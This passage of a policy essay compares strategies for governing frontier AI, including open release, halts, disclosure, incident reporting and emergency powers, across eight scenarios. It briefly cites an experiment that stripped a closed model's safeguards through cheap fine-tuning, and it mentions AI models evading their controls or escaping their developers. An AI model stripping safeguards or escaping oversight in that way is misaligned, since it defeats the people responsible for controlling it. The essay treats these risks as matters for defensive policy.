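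But many of the benefits don't require the most capable model. A smaller or older one may work well for a hospital that summarises notes or an activist who translates documents. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. A government could restrict only the few models near the frontier. This compromise is weaker if self-improvement compounds, because older models would soon be far behind and those who held the newest ones would have much more power.

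### Does restriction miss the real weakness?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the underlying problem is how easily people can retrain a model, whether or not its weights are public. Limits on publishing weights would leave this problem in place. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undermined the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by retraining it on only ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20.

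The paper also predicts that restrictions would push users towards foreign providers and unmonitored copies. Restrictions would be hardest on countries that can't train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. The paper instead proposes building controls into the chips, which could verify and record what people run on them.

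The experiment shows that closed models aren't automatically safe, but it doesn't show that they are as risky as open models, because OpenAI can still screen retraining requests or end the service. Controls built into new chips would miss the millions of chips already in use. They would be least effective if inference needs little computing power, since people could then run capable models on ordinary computers.

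### If foreign developers publish anyway

Like Hedlin, many opponents of restrictions argue that a domestic ban achieves little while Chinese companies publish similar models. Security officials partly agree. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) believe governments can no longer keep powerful AI hacking tools out of the wrong hands. OODA Loop's *Why Blocking AI Models Won't Stop the Cyber Threats They Create* similarly argues that the export controls the US government placed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later revoked, could only ever be temporary because other developers would catch up.

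The argument is sound for a model no better than those already public. Forbidding its release would prevent very little misuse and deprive the public of its benefits. But the argument doesn't show that publishing a better model is harmless. *Media Monitor* notes that in October 2026 the top eight models on one well-known leaderboard were all closed. If an American company published one of them, attackers would have it immediately instead of several months later, and defenders would lose that time. If self-improvement compounds, those months could be most of the warning anyone gets.

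The argument also does not show that foreign releases will continue. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force its companies to close their models, and Webster points out that the releases have continued. But an important Chinese regulation on generative AI gives security the same weight as development. Another danger is that each country will use the other's releases to justify its own, although both might prefer to stop.

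A government that can't prevent models from being published abroad may still be able to limit what people do with them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Better defences help wherever a model comes from, so foreign publication is a stronger reason to build resilience than to release models openly.

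### Between closed and open

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only to the extent that credible evidence suggests they can manage its risks. The steps below are an inference about how this could work.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Selected defenders, on the developer's servers | Monitor use and withdraw access |
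| Public service | Anyone, through an app or programming interface | Filter requests, ban users and switch the model off |
| Research access | Approved outsiders, who examine and retrain it on the developer's servers | Inspect altered versions and delete them |
| Restricted download | Approved institutions, on their own computers | Enforce a contract, but not retrieve a leaked copy |
| Publication | Anyone with enough computing power | Publish warnings and newer models |

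Once copies of a model leave the developer's servers, a contract or licence gives the developer little control over how they are used. Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited military use. Research access provides much of the outside scrutiny that supporters of open release want, but it doesn't help people who need independence from the developer.

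Developers can also delay publication while defenders prepare. Such a delay helps only until defenders have finished or someone else publishes an equally capable model, whichever comes first. Suppose hospitals need nine months to repair their software, but a foreign company will publish a similar model in five. Delaying longer than five months would withhold the model's benefits from the public without protecting hospitals any further. The hospitals would still need four months to finish when the foreign model came out, so the government would do better to speed up the repairs.

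Early access is most useful if the fixes reach users before attackers get a similar model. There is little evidence so far. Resilient Cyber reports an early analysis that found only one entry in the public catalogue of software flaws directly tied to Project Glasswing. The catalogue may not record every flaw the programme finds, so the number found could be much higher. Regular figures on how many fixes users have installed would be a better measure.

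Early access also lets an AI company choose whom to protect first. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. Governments could reduce this danger by publishing the criteria for early access and giving access to hospitals, water companies and volunteer software developers.

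### Verdicts for the eight cases

The verdicts below are inferences. "Resilience alone" means stronger defences, with no limits on AI development or release. "Open release" means publishing the weights of the most capable models as soon as they are ready.

| Inference | Safeguards | Self-improvement | Resilience alone | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Lasting | Bottlenecked | Holds up | Holds up, with the widest benefits |
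| Cheap | Lasting | Compounding | Could fail badly, because new dangers outpace defences | Could fail badly, because many groups can build stronger AI |
| Cheap | Removable | Bottlenecked | Could fail badly against engineered viruses, but does better against cyberattack | Could fail badly, because almost anyone can misuse the models |
| Cheap | Removable | Compounding | Probably fails badly | Fails badly |
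| Costly | Lasting | Bottlenecked | Holds up | Holds up, but changes little |
| Costly | Lasting | Compounding | Could fail badly if a company loses control of its AI | Could fail badly, though it spreads power among rich organisations |
| Costly | Removable | Bottlenecked | Holds up if defences improve before running costs fall | Holds up only if defences improve before running costs fall |
| Costly | Removable | Compounding | Could fail badly | Could fail badly, because states and rich organisations can build on the models |

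Resilience and open release fail in different ways. In the compounding cases, resilience may be too slow, but a vaccine factory or a manual fallback still reduces the harm. Open release can cause the loss by giving attackers a model they would not otherwise have had. Resilience can also do damage if defenders hand control of power grids or hospitals to AI systems that nobody fully understands. In the joint Asterisk essay, writers who disagree about much else all oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems.

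## Which measures hold up in all eight cases, and in what order should they come?

None of the main strategies for governing advanced AI holds up in all eight cases. The table lists the verdicts on each strategy. These verdicts are inferences and don't come from any published study. "Holds if" means the strategy works only under some condition. "Could fail" and "Fails" mean "could fail badly" and "fails badly".

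| Inference, safeguards, self-improvement | Current triggers | Improved triggers | Joint halt now | Prepared halt | Racing | Resilience alone | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, lasting, bottlenecked | Holds | Holds | Holds if lifted | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Cheap, lasting, compounding | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail |
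| Cheap, removable, bottlenecked | Could fail | Holds if | Holds if | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail |
| Cheap, removable, compounding | Fails | Fails | Could fail | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Costly, lasting, bottlenecked | Holds | Holds | Holds if lifted | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Costly, lasting, compounding | Could fail | Holds if | Holds if | Holds if | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail |
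| Costly, removable, bottlenecked | Holds if | Holds if | Holds if lifted | Holds if | Holds if | Holds if | Holds if |
| Costly, removable, compounding | Could fail | Holds if | Holds if | Holds if | Could fail | Could fail | Could fail |

Every strategy could fail if inference is cheap and self-improvement compounds. This is true in only two of the eight cases, but the two conditions are likely to occur together. Improved triggers and a joint halt could fail only in these two cases. However, governments can't verify a joint halt until they build an inspection system.

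Each strategy has its own main weakness:

- Current triggers: the response takes longer to start than the danger takes to arrive.
- Improved triggers: regulators can't cover many small groups, or developers abroad.
- Joint halt now: small groups continue their research with models they already have.
- Prepared halt: it starts after someone has published a dangerous model.
- Racing: the leader won't give up its lead to work on safety.
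- Resilience alone: new dangers arrive faster than people can build defences.
- Open release: nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Comparing bills by their aims would not reveal these weaknesses. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how strongly a bill emphasises each of five goals, such as national security and civil rights. By design, the tool does not assess whether the bill would work, so two bills with the same score for safety could have very different results in the fourth row.

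Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also test strategies in eight worlds, defined by whether AI will reach superintelligence or plateau, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the most capable AI. They argue that the right policy can reverse from one world to another. When China is racing, for example, they want the United States to guard model weights closely if superintelligence is possible and copying is hard, but suggest that it may do better to publish safe versions of important systems if AI plateaus and copying is easy.

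Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Feldman advise officials to start from the world they think most likely and then hedge against the worst ones. They would sort policies by whether they work in several worlds, whether officials can reverse them, and how much damage they would do if the expected world didn't arrive. The sorting is useful even if officials can't agree on which world is most likely, because they can begin with measures that help in some worlds and do no serious harm in any. A measure can pass this test even if it wouldn't prevent a catastrophe by itself.

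### What rival strategies have in common

Two RAND studies look for steps that people with different strategies could support. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe six archetypal strategies and recommend several "no-regret" steps as the foundation of a comprehensive one. ChatGPT wrote a summary of the study for Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, *RAND's Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, which is a weaker authority than the study itself. It lists the aims of the six strategies as:

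- leading in AI technology
- spreading AI through the American economy
- making the United States the centre of global AI networks
- ensuring safety and alignment at home
- sharing the benefits among Americans
- sharing them with the rest of the world

The eight cases imply that technological leadership matters most if AI self-improvement compounds, and that spreading AI through the economy matters relatively more if self-improvement is bottlenecked. A government that chose only one of these aims would be relying on a guess about whether self-improvement compounds.

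In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) recommend two foundations that depend on each other: a way of living alongside AI that leaves people meaningful control over their future, and a security system among rival states that is stable enough for that way of living to be built. In an outline of that work for Fudan University, Yuan (2026) highlights an interest that the United States and China share, "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

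Agreement on a goal this broad doesn't settle much, because people who want to race and people who want to halt can both say they are protecting their country's future choices. Opponents accepting the same concrete measure is more informative. In the joint Asterisk essay, both camps accepted disclosure and independent audits.

Five measures come up often in this debate: disclosure of internal capabilities, access for outside evaluators, incident reporting, emergency powers prepared in advance, and research on verification. "Low-regret" describes them more accurately than "no-regret", the term people use, because each uses resources that a government could have saved if the danger never comes.

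### Reports from companies, and people to check them

Under a disclosure rule, a company would regularly tell a government agency how its best internal models score on agreed tests, how much computing power it uses for research, and how much of that research is done by AI.

If self-improvement compounds, these reports may be the only early warning. If self-improvement is bottlenecked, they would show the acceleration levelling off, and the government could relax its rules. If safeguards are removable, defenders would learn several months in advance what open-weight models will be able to do.

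Large companies can collect these figures cheaply, but rivals might learn from any that leaked. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. An agency could receive the full figures and publish only a summary, with a statement from the evaluators on whether the withheld evidence would change the conclusion. Without that statement, the public might take a heavily redacted report as proof that nothing was wrong.

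Disclosure also fails if the most important developer doesn't have to report. American officials, for example, would learn nothing about a laboratory in Beijing from a domestic reporting rule. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, lists this among the possible failures of a rule that would make domestic computing providers report large training runs. It gives older examples of the same problem, such as flags of convenience, which let shipowners register vessels under another country's laws.

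Outside evaluators can check whether a company's reports are true, if they have access to its unreleased models, internal data and staff. These checks are useful in every case because companies have reasons to play down both dangers and weaknesses. But giving evaluators this access lets more people see valuable secrets, and there are few qualified evaluators.

The larger danger is false reassurance, so a pass should not replace other protections. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of models are dangerous, and that evaluators catch 70% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. A model that passes still has a 3.6% chance of being dangerous. If a regulator then dropped a security measure that would have prevented 80% of the harm, people would be in more danger than if the regulator had kept the measure and never hired evaluators.

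### Reporting incidents

An incident-reporting law would require developers, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure to report serious harm and near misses within a fixed time. If safeguards are removable, the reports would reveal new kinds of misuse. If self-improvement compounds, they might reveal that automated researchers are evading their controls. Even in the mildest cases, companies could learn from one another's accidents.

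*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on two precedents. The International Health Regulations require countries to report signs of an outbreak within a set time, so that others don't have to wait for certainty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so that officials don't have to agree on terms during an emergency.

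AI incidents are harder to classify. Mengesha's examples are a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures, psychological harm that builds up slowly among vulnerable users, and a model that escapes its developer's control but can't improve itself. A narrow definition would miss some of these, but a broad one could leave officials with too many trivial reports to handle.

Companies may also hide incidents to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Regulators could offer lighter penalties for prompt reports and heavier ones for concealment. But many reports will describe harm that has already happened, so incident reporting can't replace earlier warnings.

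### Emergency powers

Legislatures can pass laws in advance that let officials act quickly in defined emergencies. For example, a law might let officials order a company to pause a training run or keep a model's weights private, or order a cloud company to cut off a customer running a stolen model. If no emergency comes, the main downside is the work spent writing the law and training people to apply it.

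RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* gives a historical reason to prepare. American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. They then had to rebuild their strategies in a hurry.

Of the five measures, emergency powers could do the most harm. A government might use them to punish a company it dislikes or to take control of AI for itself. Honest mistakes are likely too. A test with a 10% false alarm rate, run every three months, has a 57% chance of giving at least one false alarm in two years.

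The law should therefore list each power and the evidence needed to use it. Each order could expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed it, and the whole law could expire after a few years unless the legislature renewed it. Emergency powers without such limits aren't low-regret measures, particularly if bottlenecks would leave governments holding them for decades without needing them.

### Research on verification

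Verification researchers look for ways to check what someone is doing with AI chips without learning their commercial or military secrets. If self-improvement compounds, rival governments need these methods before they can trust each other to stop or slow down. If it is bottlenecked, governments could use some of the same methods to enforce export controls and ordinary safety rules.

Researchers can do much of this work without restricting anyone, so a government loses little if it never uses the results. But the work is slow, since tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips may take two to five years to develop.

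Verification is least useful where inference takes little compute, because much of the activity may take place at small sites. A government that could see every large data centre might wrongly conclude that it could see all dangerous research. Whoever controls built-in monitoring could also use it to watch ordinary users or shut down a political opponent's computers. Governments should therefore decide who will control the technology before they install it.

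### Planning when to change course

Disclosures and incident reports are useful only if someone acts on them. Dutch water planners can't predict how far the sea will rise or how much water farms will need, so they have to decide how to respond to evidence that arrives slowly. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) suggests that planners choose a sequence of actions instead of one fixed plan.

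The planners first define success, for example as no floods and enough fresh water for a century. They then estimate each action's tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop meeting that goal. The date when an action reaches its tipping point is its sell-by date, which depends on the scenario. The planners work out which actions could take over and draw the possible routes like a metro map, with stations where they can switch from one action to another.

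In a simplified example about the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water, Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that existing policy would work for about 30 years and that small improvements would add about ten more. To prevent floods after that, the government could let the lake rise with the sea and build higher dikes, or keep the water level down with large pumps. If it chose pumps and kept the present water level, it could no longer raise the lake to store more water.

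Planners also have to allow for the time a switch takes. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, find the latest moment to decide by counting back from the tipping point by the time needed to study, prepare and carry out the next action. An early, uncertain signal is enough to begin preparations, while a strong one indicates that the tipping point is likely to come.

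A signpost is more useful if people can measure it, if it is timely, reliable and convincing, and if it is connected to an institution that can act. A signpost may do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. For example, flood damage is convincing, but rising seas give an earlier warning. Similarly, a serious AI attack would persuade more politicians than a change in the cost of running a model, but would leave them less time to respond.

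### An example with two changes

Suppose that in January 2027 a government believes that inference is costly, safeguards are removable and self-improvement is bottlenecked. It lets developers publish most models because using them for a serious cyberattack costs at least $50,000, which few groups can afford. The policy stops being suitable when that cost falls to $1,000.

The next policy would stop developers from publishing models with dangerous cyber skills and give defenders early access to those models. The switch takes nine months, mostly because hospitals and water companies have to repair their software. These figures are invented, except for the rates at which prices fall, which come from the range of published estimates.

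| Fall in price per year | Sell-by date | Latest moment to decide | Cost of an attack at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | After 29 months | After 20 months | $3,300 |
| 13-fold | After 18 months | After 9 months | $6,800 |
| 73-fold | After 11 months | After 2 months | $25,000 |

Since nobody knows how fast prices will fall, the government sets the trigger at $25,000. If prices fall only 5-fold a year, it switches about 15 months earlier than necessary, and the public loses the use of some open-weight models during that time. If it instead set the trigger at $3,300 and prices fell 73-fold a year, attackers would have more than five months before the repairs were complete.

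A year after the switch, company reports suggest that self-improvement has begun to compound. Two of the three facts have now changed. An early signal might be one company doubling its pace of research. The government would then send more evaluators to the leading companies and warn its treaty partners that it may need to act. A strong signal would be software that keeps improving faster without extra research chips, in which case the government would impose a speed limit or begin the halt it has prepared.

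If the government still had to pass a law and train inspectors, it might need 18 months to act, during which AI time horizons would grow 32-fold by the earlier calculation. If it had already finished those preparations, it might act in six weeks, during which time horizons would grow by about a third.

By now the government is in the fourth row of the table, where every strategy could fail. Its earlier switch improved its chances by reducing the number of dangerous models in public hands and the number of groups a halt has to reach. It can do much less about models that developers published earlier or in other countries.

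Both facts could change at once, because automated research makes models cheaper to run. If self-improvement began to compound during the nine-month switch, the cost of an attack could fall to $1,000 before the repairs were finished. The government therefore also needs a plan for going straight from its starting policy to a speed limit or a halt.

This method has had little testing at such speed. In the Dutch example, planners had decades before the existing policy stopped working, while an AI policy might have less than a year. Haasnoot and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to prove any planning method works, since nobody can follow two plans in the same world and compare the results.

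### A registry of planned responses

A government's plan may depend on companies and agencies that have their own plans. Companies' safety policies cover how to prevent disasters in much more detail than how everyone should work together if prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to address this problem.

An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and a public authority would run the registry. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would cause them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and test them in exercises. Sensitive plans could stay confidential among the organisations that need them.

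Suppose a thief runs a stolen model on rented chips. The AI company expects the cloud provider to cut off the thief within an hour. The provider plans to wait for a government order, and the government plans to wait for a full report from the AI company, which takes three days. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but together they let the thief use the model for three days. The registry could reveal this problem before a theft.

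Mengesha supports the proposal with experiments on climate cooperation. When players didn't know where a catastrophic threshold was, they stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they wanted to cooperate. This evidence only partly supports the registry, because members would learn how others planned to respond but still wouldn't know how close they were to danger.

Companies benefit from speed and gain little from preparations that mostly protect others, so they may file weak plans. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The bond would have to be large, because a company earning $1 billion a month from a model is unlikely to switch it off to save $50 million.

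Even honest plans could fail if the panel leaves out the crisis that actually happens, or if members treat filing a plan as a substitute for being ready. Organisations could also promise things they can't or won't do. Mengesha warns that companies or officials might capture the process, a long-standing worry about regulation. Carvão and colleagues recall George Stigler's 1971 argument that regulated companies have much stronger reasons to influence rules than scattered consumers do.

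The registry could begin with a few scenarios, some willing members, a reviewer and regular exercises. One country or two allies could start it, as long as they used compatible procedures that others could join later. Members could still change their plans under pressure, as Anthropic has changed its safety policy, but the authority would have a dated copy of their original promises.

### Are these measures too weak?

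Low-regret measures are acceptable in every case partly because they restrict little. A company could report its capabilities, give evaluators access, file a response plan and still build a system that nobody can control. In the worst cases, a government that adopted only these measures would see the disaster coming but would not prevent it.

Supporters can reply that the measures are meant to make stronger action possible in time. Under the invented payoffs used earlier for a halt, preparing loses 5 points if self-improvement is bottlenecked. If self-improvement compounds, preparing gains 150 points when the halt comes in time and 5 when it doesn't.

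Preparing has the higher expected value if the chance of compounding is above about 6%, assuming an even chance of halting in time. If the chance of halting in time is only 10%, the chance of compounding must be above about 20%. Preparation can therefore be worthwhile even if it will probably fail, but the case for it is much stronger if the government is ready to act.

The reply is weaker if preparation becomes an excuse for delay. After paying for evaluators and exercises, politicians may feel they have dealt with the problem, and companies may argue at each trigger that one more test is needed. A legislature could reduce this danger by making the agreed response start automatically unless officials publicly decide to stop it. There may also be no stronger action left to take if many people already have models capable of automated research and can run them cheaply.

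### What should come first

A government should start early on measures that take a long time to work, even if it may not need them for years. It should delay irreversible steps until it has the best evidence. The order below is an inference from these two principles.

| When | What to do | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Require disclosure and incident reports, admit evaluators and secure model weights | These are quick to start, and the reports help to set later triggers |
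| Now, for use later | Fund verification research, pass limited emergency powers and strengthen defences | These may take years to be ready |
| After an early signal | Expand evaluation, rehearse the response and temporarily hold back the weights of the most capable models | Officials can reverse these steps if it is a false alarm |
| After a strong signal | Limit the speed of development or begin a halt | These steps cost too much to take without good evidence |
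| Only after worst-case tests | Publish the weights of the most capable models | Nobody can reverse publication |

A government can start on one row before finishing the previous one. For example, a registry could begin with the reporting rules, and its exercises would show which emergency powers officials lacked.

Some preparations may already be too late. If chip monitoring takes three years to build and a government needs a halt in two, it will have to rely on cruder methods such as on-site inspections and satellite images. It should develop these alongside chip monitoring and base its triggers on the methods it can use.
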